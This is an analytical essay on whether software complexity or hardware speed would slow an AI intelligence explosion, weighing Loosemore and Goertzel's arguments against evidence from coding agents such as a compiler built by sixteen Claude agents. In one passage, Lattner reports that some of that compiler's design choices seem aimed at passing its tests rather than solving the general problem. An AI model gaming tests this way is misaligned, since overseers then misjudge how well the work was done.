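# Software complexity and clock speed as limits on an intelligence explosion

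## The argument and its two parts

An intelligence explosion is a rise from human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI that makes discoveries 100 to 1,000 times as fast as humans do, with AI making the improvements. One disputed obstacle is software complexity, the difficulty of improving a program because of its size, its interacting parts and the rarity of good changes. If the difficulty is great enough, even an AI that understood its own program might find few ways to improve it. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel gave this objection two short answers. They argued that such an AI could use programming tools more directly than any human can, and so improve its software more than humans have. They added that if the software stayed hard to improve, the AI could still run it on faster hardware.

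The idea Loosemore and Goertzel were defending comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Loosemore and Goertzel end the quotation there, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

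Good had sketched the mechanism three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There, the builders educate a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, and explained in a note that he meant development far faster than in any science before. In the 2011 argument, too, the machine knows how it is built, and the pace of discovery is the measure of the explosion.

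This reasoning has a gap, though. Even if a machine is better than people at designing machines, each further improvement may be harder to reach than the last, in which case the series would proceed slowly or stop. On 19 January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email discussion list what the key limiting factor is on how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He had come from a workshop where some participants expected self-improving AI to outrun society's ability to adapt, while others thought it would develop slowly enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. He offered seven candidates: economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, the demand for hardware against the supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

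Loosemore and Goertzel went through the list and argued that no item on it is likely to be a significant bottleneck. But they were answering the objection that an intelligence explosion would not happen at all, while Sandberg had asked what sets its speed. Even if software complexity would not prevent an explosion, it could still limit how fast one happens.

### Programs, tools and weights

The two replies depend on the ideas of source code, compilers, interpreters and formal verification. Source code is the text, written in a programming language, that programmers read and edit. A processor cannot run source code as written. A compiler is a program that translates it into another form, usually the processor's own instructions, before the program runs. An interpreter is a program that carries out source code directly, step by step. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish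 that a program meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of those cases.

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network does better on examples or tasks. The code that trains and runs a network is ordinary source code, but the weights are not, and recompiling the code does not change what the network has learned. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI.

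Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Loosemore and Goertzel wrote of an AI's software without distinguishing code from weights. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, also use the word broadly, to include training algorithms, artificially generated training data, improvements made after the main training run and better ways of using compute while a model runs. An AI that set out to improve its software today would therefore spend much of its time looking for better ways to train a successor, and less of it editing, line by line, a program that contains its intelligence.

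### The premises

The argument concerns what Loosemore and Goertzel call a self-understanding, human-level AGI. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad range of human intellectual abilities, and the two adjectives narrow it to one as able as good human AI researchers, including at understanding and redesigning its own system. A machine that could only run a household would not do. Set out in steps, the reply to the objection from software complexity goes like this:

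1. A self-understanding, human-level AGI exists.
2. It understands its own software at least as well as a human being can.
3. It can work directly with compilers, interpreters and verification systems, as a human brain cannot, and so it can improve its software well beyond what humans have managed.
4. If the software stays hard to improve all the same, the AGI can leave it as it is and find hardware that runs a thousand times as fast.
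5. Either gain is enough for an intelligence explosion.
6. Software complexity therefore does not prevent one.

Step 3 is the tool-access argument, and step 4 is the clock-speed fallback. Either is supposed to be enough on its own, so a critic has to block both, or grant one and show that it falls short of 100 times the human rate.

Loosemore and Goertzel rely mainly on clock speed. They make the point about hardware first, and say that tool access is "not a 100% critical point" because they can always fall back on clock speed. In a 2011 forum discussion headed *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, one commenter complained that the essay spends too little time on software complexity, and that designing hardware involves hard computing problems of its own. Another called clock speed the "killer argument", then pointed out that the AI, like human engineers, would have only its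 existing intelligence to use in raising it.

The tool-access argument is weaker than its place in the list suggests. It holds that digital machinery suits software development better than the brain does, and that an AGI could connect to programming tools without reading a screen or typing. This is a reason to expect some advantage over human programmers, but nothing in the essay connects "significantly beyond" human efforts with a factor of 100. The writer Ted Chiang has argued from the case of compilers that compile themselves that such gains soon stop. Half of step 5 is therefore an assertion, while the other half, that a thousandfold speed-up would be enough, at least gives the right figure.

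Loosemore and Goertzel treat step 2 as true almost by definition. They reason that an AGI has all the forms of intelligence that humans have, and that by the time one exists, at least some humans will understand how to design one, so the AGI will be able to understand it as well. The futurist Peter Bishop, replying to the 2012 book version of their essay, denied the claim about human understanding. He argued that people might build an AGI without understanding why it works, and gave neural networks as an example. If Bishop is right, the tool-access argument loses its support. The fallback argument could still hold, because designing a faster chip takes knowledge of chips, and the AGI could run on that chip without knowing how its own mind works.

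The two researchers do not argue for the first step. Their argument begins when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work" at a research laboratory, and they treat whether or when anyone can build such a system as a separate debate. They allow that software complexity might well prevent the first AGI, but they count that as a different objection. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in *The Singularity* (2010), where he judged that software is the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI because researchers still had to find the right algorithms. His point concerns reaching human level and has no direct bearing on what happens afterwards.

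The separation is logically fair, but it discards some evidence. If human-level AI arrived only after decades of work by many thousands of people, that history would give some indication of how much work the next improvement would take. A single AGI that matched one good researcher would add little to that workforce.

### What "1,000H" means

Loosemore and Goertzel write 1H for human-level general intelligence and set their target two to three orders of magnitude higher, at 100H to 1,000H. They admit that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range. The unit gets its content from their account of what a 1,000H world would be like, in which AI finds new knowledge and makes inventions at 1,000 times the present human rate. An AGI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, if the whole factor lay in the speed of thought. (The example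 is a little generous. A day at that speed holds about two years and nine months of thinking, and Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905. But the order of magnitude is about right.)

Reading H as a rate of discovery keeps the unit usable even if intelligence has no single correct scale. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, illustrates the problem of scale with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, and if that strength is measured directly, by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is the true one. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another, but it is at least meaningful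 to say that one makes a thousand times as many discoveries per year.

One AGI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a researcher does the work of about 1,000 researchers, and the world employs millions. Yet Loosemore and Goertzel also say that a 1,000H AGI might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in one year, which is 1,000 times the output of the whole species. That would take a great many copies. They do rely on copying elsewhere in the essay, and concede that if the first AGI needs a supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but probably not a million. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, more explicitly describe an explosion that ends in systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole.

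Under the heading "smarter versus faster", Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two ways to raise H. An increase in "depth of thought" improves the AI's mechanisms of thought, while an increase in clock speed runs the same mechanisms faster. They think depth is harder to increase and may have fundamental limits that nobody yet understands, whereas they regard speed increases as mundane and reliable. They count both as gains in intelligence, because even a human level of creativity achieves more when it runs a thousand times as fast.

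The phrase "clock speed" is too broad here. Strictly, it means the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Thinking speed, or how much step-by-step thought a system completes per hour of real time, also depends on factors such as how quickly data moves between memory and processor. The rate of discovery depends on still more, including how long experiments take. The fallback works only if the thousandfold gain carries through both steps, from cycles to thoughts and from thoughts to discoveries. In his 1965 paper, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good wrote that computers had about a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once.

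Chalmers, by contrast, stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. He separates an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" and holds that either could in principle occur without the other. By his definitions, the clock-speed fallback could produce only a speed explosion. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and Loosemore and Goertzel may count speed if what matters is the pace of discovery. But they are less consistent when they add that an explosion should be able to produce systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. A mouse running a thousand times as fast would presumably still be unable to do physics, so the fallback can meet their numerical target without meeting this one.

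Loosemore and Goertzel decline to say how quickly the rise to 1,000H must happen, and Bishop criticises them for this in his reply. They allow that even a rise lasting a century would be an explosion of sorts. This standard is very lenient, because a thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. Over a century, that takes one doubling every ten years, or growth of roughly 7 per cent a year with no acceleration.

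The philosopher David Thorstad uses a much stricter definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), requiring a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence. He notes that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to qualify, since a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year and twenty years at one doubling every two years. By contrast, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the same rise takes 17.9 months. Thorstad includes Loosemore and Goertzel's target among the claims he doubts, but his case is against accelerating growth. Even if he is entirely right about that, steady growth could still reach 1,000H and meet Loosemore and Goertzel's terms.

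### Ceiling, slowdown or delay

The claim that software complexity caps an intelligence explosion could mean that AI stops improving at some level, that it keeps improving but only at ordinary rates, or that the explosion comes later than expected. The two replies are not equally effective against these three versions.

The first part of the argument is that intelligence may have a ceiling. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain, natural or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation above a certain number of neurons, much as companies and countries can be too large. He found other explanations of why people are not cleverer more acceptable, such as the size of head a human body can carry, and he thought it "odds on" that machines face no ceiling at human level. Forethought gives the idea a mathematical form. Let A be an AI's ability, f(A) the rate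 at which AI-driven research would raise it, and g(A) a drag that starts close to zero and grows with ability, perhaps because the system's size and complexity hamper it. Ability then rises at the rate f(A) − g(A) and stops rising when g(A) equals f(A), which can happen well below the ability of the best physically possible design.

Programming tools do not remove a ceiling of this kind. A verifier can show that a proposed change meets its specification, but it cannot produce a better program if none exists. The tool-access argument therefore also depends on the premise that much better software exists and that an AI can reach it through changes it is able to make. In a research note they describe as tentative, Davidson and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much better software could be. They project that training a future large model would take about 100,000 times as much computation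 as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime, and infer that training could become at least that much more efficient. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by between 10,000 and a trillion. The middle of the resulting range is about 13 orders of magnitude. Training efficiency is not the same as H, and much of the estimate is guesswork, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for the ceiling to be just above human level. They add that progress could slow long before it approached the limit.

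The fallback argument allows for a ceiling on software. Even if depth of thought stayed at the human level forever, discoveries could still come faster, provided that they need only more thinking time. The defender has to rule out both a ceiling on hardware and the possibility that the important discoveries require deeper thought.

A slowdown is a stronger objection to the tool-access argument. In this scenario, improvements never run out, but each takes so much more effort than the last that AI progress is no faster than when people did the work. A one-time advantage from tools doesn't answer this objection. If tools made the AI five times as productive as a human team, and the next round of improvements were five times as hard to find, the advantage would be gone. A defender has to show that the AI's gain in each round outweighs the added difficulty of the next, but the 2011 essay compares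 the AI with human programmers only at a single moment. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses this gap and argues that the empirical evidence suggests feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

The fallback doesn't need such feedback. Forethought points out that AI that sped up research tenfold would deliver a decade of progress each year, even if the shape of the progress curve stayed the same. A thousandfold gain in thinking speed would do more, even if the underlying problems kept getting harder at the usual rate. But that gain requires faster hardware. Chalmers describes an optimistic case, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which designers need two years of their own thinking time to double computing speed and are themselves running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes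 two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold gain take less than four years. Without that loop, ten doublings at two years each take twenty years, which is still well within the century that Loosemore and Goertzel allow. Ordinary hardware progress could therefore meet their standard if clock speeds still doubled every two years, but one could then ask whether the chip industry, rather than AI, was improving AI.

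A delay counts against Loosemore and Goertzel's conclusion only if it exceeds a century, so neither reply has to rule out a shorter one. But delay matters a good deal for Sandberg's question and for anyone who has to prepare. Loosemore and Goertzel compare a first AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months, and call the difference fairly minor as far as the underlying processes go. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second.

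On this count the fallback is the weaker of the two. Forethought estimates that one round of improvement takes seconds for the programs that wrap around a finished model and direct its work, months for a better main training run, and decades for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI that gave up on improving its software because the code was too complex would be left with the slower rounds.

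## What makes software hard to improve, and how AI agents cope with it

Besides interacting parts and the rarity of good changes, software complexity can include two other obstacles. The program's task may itself be complicated, and finding an improvement may take more calculation than any computer can supply. An AI with perfect recall of its own code would escape some of these obstacles but not others. How well the tool-access argument works therefore depends on which obstacle the objector means.

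### Parts that affect one another

A program with n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, and a change to one part can disrupt the other part in any of its pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 1,000 parts make 499,500, so a program with 100 times as many parts has about 11,000 times as many pairs. Some faults occur only when three or more parts interact, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added part.

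Programmers limit these interactions by dividing a program into modules, each of which exposes only a few functions to the rest, so most of the half million pairs do not interact. But the divisions are imperfect, and a person who maintains a large program cannot keep track of all the remaining connections.

Perfect recall would help a good deal here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the AI company uses its own Claude models, reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in their heads. But an AI that remembers every line still has to work out what happens when two of them run together. The size of the software would therefore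 slow such an AI too, though much less than it slows people.

### Complexity in the task itself

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks distinguished essential complexity from accidental complexity. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. A program that calculates taxes has to contain every exemption in the tax law, however elegant its code. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and methods of the day, such as an awkward programming language or a slow compiler.

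Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up less than nine-tenths of the effort, removing all of them gives less than a tenfold gain. For better tools alone to give a hundredfold gain, at least 99 per cent of the effort would have to be accidental.

This is a problem for the tool-access argument, since a direct connection to a compiler removes only the accidental work of typing, waiting and reading screens. Perfect recall adds little, because remembering the tax law does not make it simpler. But Brooks assumed that people would keep doing the essential work at a human pace. An AI that thought better or faster would shorten that work too, though the gain would come from its thinking rather than its tools.

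### Few good changes among many

A program one million characters long, written with the 95 characters that a standard keyboard can type, can be changed in 94 million ways by replacing one character and in more than four quadrillion ways by replacing two. Nearly all of these changes make no difference, make the program worse or stop it from running. Remembering every failed attempt would barely help, because it would rule out only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Improving the program requires good guesses about where to look and a way to test each guess with little time and compute.

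AI does very well at improving software when changes are quick and easy to test. Each time Anthropic releases a model, its researchers give the new model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that they do not carry over to real training runs.

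Changes meant to make a large network reason better may show their effect only after an expensive training run, so the AI can try far fewer of them. The rarity of good changes would limit even an AI with perfect recall when each trial is slow or expensive, as it is in much of the work of designing a successor.

### Problems that are hard for every computer

Some calculations are hard for any machine. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a method that finds solutions quickly in every case would also solve a whole family of equally hard problems. Nobody knows such a method. One example is graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. A version of it arises when a compiler assigns a program's variables to the few storage slots inside a processor, since two variables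 in use at the same moment cannot share a slot. Another example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of points, which arises in circuit design.

If an exact method's running time doubles with every item added, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Perfect recall does not remove this limit either. If better programs and better chips both depended on exact answers to such problems, the objection would weaken the clock-speed fallback as well as the tool-access argument, because the fallback requires someone to design a faster chip.

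The writer Ramez Naam turned this into an argument against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, since the square root of two is about 70 per cent of two. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this cannot be literally right, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor with very little effort by copying itself.

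Gwern also replies more broadly that the theorems usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer, even in the worst case, which engineers seldom need. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem, as they do when they mark lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot needn't see as well as a person. Computers play Go far better than people do, even though it is computationally hard in the relevant sense.

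The theory also leaves out constant factors by design. It describes how running time grows as a problem gets larger and ignores how long each step takes. Running time may grow in the same way on two machines even when one is hundreds or thousands of times as fast as the other because of better code or specialised chips.

Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects. On 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score about 94 per cent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so to win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

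I take the first two points to be decisive against the claim that complexity theory forbids an explosion.

Compilers and chip designers already approximate solutions to NP-complete problems, and their products still improve. The chess example is less persuasive, because a slight edge can win a match, but an intelligence explosion requires 100 times as many discoveries, which a slight edge does not produce. Gwern also accepts that returns may diminish, but answers that an AI can obtain more compute, which makes the difficulty the supply of chips and money rather than mathematics.

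### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" on science. They argued that as researchers understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example was the brain. Economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with neural circuits that evolution has refined one by one. According to AI Impacts' outline in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen thought the brake also slows AI research and concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045.

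The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts they were attacking, replied within a week. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that they had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He also argued that the genome holds too little information to specify every brain circuit separately. He estimated that it holds about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of them for the brain, which is less than many software systems contain. He attributed most of the brain's intricacy to repeated structures and learning.

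Kurzweil's point has a parallel in neural networks, where a fairly short training program can produce an enormous set of weights. An AI trying to improve its successor might therefore have much less code to edit than you would expect from the complexity of its mind, though even a short program can be hard to improve.

Allen and Greaves were writing about progress toward human-level AI, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel assume it has already been reached. The complexity brake matters to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument only if each advance after that point still makes the next one harder, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has since used the idea in that way. AI Impacts judged that Allen's case was too qualitative to settle the matter and that comparable measures of progress were needed. Some measurements are now available from coding agents, at least for ordinary software. These agents are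 AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and editing files as they go.

### A compiler by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an unusually large test of AI agents. Carlini had 16 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access, write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

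Each agent ran in a loop, starting a new task as soon as it finished the last. Every session began without memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second agent to choose another. No agent was in charge. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment, because an agent that works alone will solve the wrong problem if its tests are faulty.

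The compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiled the database programs SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the emulator QEMU and the game Doom, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. When Carlini tried the same project with earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

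Interaction between parts caused trouble in two ways. First, the agents could divide the work while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix, but compiling Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one, so that each agent could work on a different bug. Second, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required another technique.

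Near the end, the agents also often broke existing features as they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic checks to prevent this. The checks helped, but when he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke what already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

The compiler had considerable limitations. The agents could not write a small enough version of a component that Linux needs to start on x86 processors. Theirs was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler used GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty. Even with all optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with them all off. Carlini called the Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

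Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a milestone because the agents had kept a coherent structure across a whole system. He compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project. But several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. He also saw nothing new in it. The model had learned from GCC and from LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, and he thought it had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust.

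The compiler is limited evidence about self-improvement, because the agents had decades of published designs to draw on and a finished compiler to check their work against. An AI trying to surpass every existing AI would have neither. But the project is evidence against the idea that size alone makes software too hard for AI, because a 100,000-line program has many interacting parts and the agents got most of them to work.

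Later projects went further in some respects. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler that agents wrote from scratch in Rust, over 123.4 hours and 1,019 recorded agent sessions. It passed all 220 reported cases in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another. The four failures involved non-standard C extensions that the project had excluded by policy. The compiler also retained verified repairs as it grew, which Carlini's had struggled to do. The two are not directly comparable, though, because passing a few hundred test cases is easier than compiling Linux.

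In June 2026 the security researcher Matt Suiche reported a similar feat with an operating system. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a Rust program modelled on the core of Windows that starts up in an emulator and passes all its own tests. The whole project took a few weeks and involved a change of model, so the 38 minutes cover only part of it. These results do not establish that the program could replace the original.

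### Code at Anthropic

The software that matters most to the argument is AI companies' own. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported a later figure of over 90 per cent from the company's October securities filing.

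These numbers depend on which code is counted. Anthropic notes that its leaders had already cited 90 per cent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure counts only lines merged for production use. It probably understates Claude's share, because the company cannot trace every line and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

The amount of code has risen even faster. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much by the third quarter, according to the filing. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In the other compiler project, for example, one agent accidentally added a 74,107-line file of machine-generated output, which would have counted as highly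 productive work by this measure.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. A fourfold gain is within the tenfold limit that Brooks set for any single technique, and far below a hundredfold.

Many of Anthropic's staff believed that the quality of Claude's code was worse than that of human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal to it by May 2026, though not all staff agreed. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year. Quality here includes whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it, which is the part relevant to complexity. Anthropic makes and sells Claude, so studies of other codebases are a useful check on these opinions.

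### How code ages when agents maintain it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. The agents saw a description of what the program should do, but never the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text, then has to add support for other programming languages, then for searches based on code structure, and so on. An agent that builds the tool around Python at the first stage has to undo that choice later.

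None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages. The tests were cumulative, so a mistake at one stage could also cause failures at later ones. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start of a problem and the end.

The researchers also measured the structure of the code. They gave each function a weight equal to its number of independent paths times the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with more than ten such paths, so it rises when an agent keeps adding cases to a function that is already complex. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion increased in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight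 stages.

For comparison, the team measured 473 Python projects by human programmers.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The rates of increase are not fully comparable, because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human steps are sampled from the history of existing projects. The gap in average levels is harder to dismiss.

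Newer models did not all write tidier code. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but it rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Instructions to avoid sloppy code lowered GPT 5.5's erosion to 0.21, below the human average, but also cut the share of stages it solved from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Even with these instructions, the code still got worse from stage to stage in most cases.

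Untidy code matters to an intelligence explosion only if it makes the next improvement harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The study took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the later changes twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from the agent's own. The task, the agent and the tests stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the inherited code or from chance. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

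Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When earlier features also had to keep working, agents succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time on the developers' code and 19.6 per cent on their own. At the first change, where both versions started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the other direction.

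Agents did worse on their own earlier code than on the developers' almost entirely because their code already contained errors. In 68 per cent of cases, the inherited code failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9 per cent of those cases ended with everything working. When the agents' earlier code passed all its tests, the disadvantage disappeared, with agents succeeding 56.6 per cent of the time on their own code and 54.3 per cent on the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind unfixed failures more than they leave behind code that is hard to work with.

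The two studies cover different situations, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence on erosion. Pan and colleagues followed only three changes, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines long in a project of under 2,000 lines. Tangled code might take more than three changes to do harm. The failures, by contrast, did harm at once. Perfect recall would not have prevented them, because the agents never saw the tests in question and in many cases had failed the earlier task without knowing it. An AI that improved itself over many rounds would face the same danger if it could not tell which of its earlier changes had gone wrong.

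Studies of code in everyday use give mixed evidence on whether AI tools lower its quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The average number of new warnings about complex code rose from 7.59 to 22.92 per project per month. Part of that rise may reflect a larger amount of code, since the study also links adoption to faster development. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 changes by five commercial agents with a matched set by humans, all made between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents' changes were not always less durable, as projects later withdrew 11.5 per cent of the human changes, 14.5 per cent of those by the agent Devin and 6.1 per cent of those by OpenAI's Codex.

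Human checking seems to account for some of the variation. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked what happened to human and agent contributions after 182 projects accepted them. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of changes a project accepted without review, the burden of maintaining agents' code was about 6 per cent higher on average. This association fits the finding that undetected failures are the main problem, but it does not prove that skipping review caused the extra work.

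Review takes time, however, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check every proposed change before it can be merged. Staff ran the same check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at such work had missed those bugs.

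## Whether an AI can understand its own design

Loosemore and Goertzel name "one absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion: an AGI must become smart enough to understand its own design. This requires more than finding a bug, which an AI can do without understanding how the whole system produces its results.

An AI could understand its own design in at least three senses. It could have a complete description of itself, be able to predict what a change to that description would do, or know which change would make it better. Improvement depends mostly on the third. A complete description is much easier to get, but it gives the AI little help in predicting the effects of changes or choosing good ones.

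### A program that prints itself

It can seem impossible for a program to contain its own full text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. The way out is to use one piece of text twice. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

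Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. A one-line program in the language Python works in the same way:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template, and %r marks a gap in it. The final command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the program's own 41 characters. Programmers call such a program a quine.

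The mathematician John von Neumann used the same trick in the late 1940s to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine copies a tape of instructions without interpreting it, follows the instructions to build a new machine, and attaches the copy to the new machine. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the parallel and trace both cases to a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

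Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that there are programs that "can refer to their own texts" (*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, 2013). Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program text into another program text. The theorem guarantees that some program e computes the same function as f(e). If f turns each text x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own text. Other choices of f give a program that counts its own characters, or one that simulates its own first thousand steps.

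The theorem also has a less encouraging side. Suppose that f is an automatic improver, which rewrites any program it receives. Then at least one program computes the same thing after the rewrite as before, so no fixed recipe changes what every program does, let alone for the better. (The recipe could still make that program faster, since the theorem concerns only what a program computes and ignores how long it takes.)

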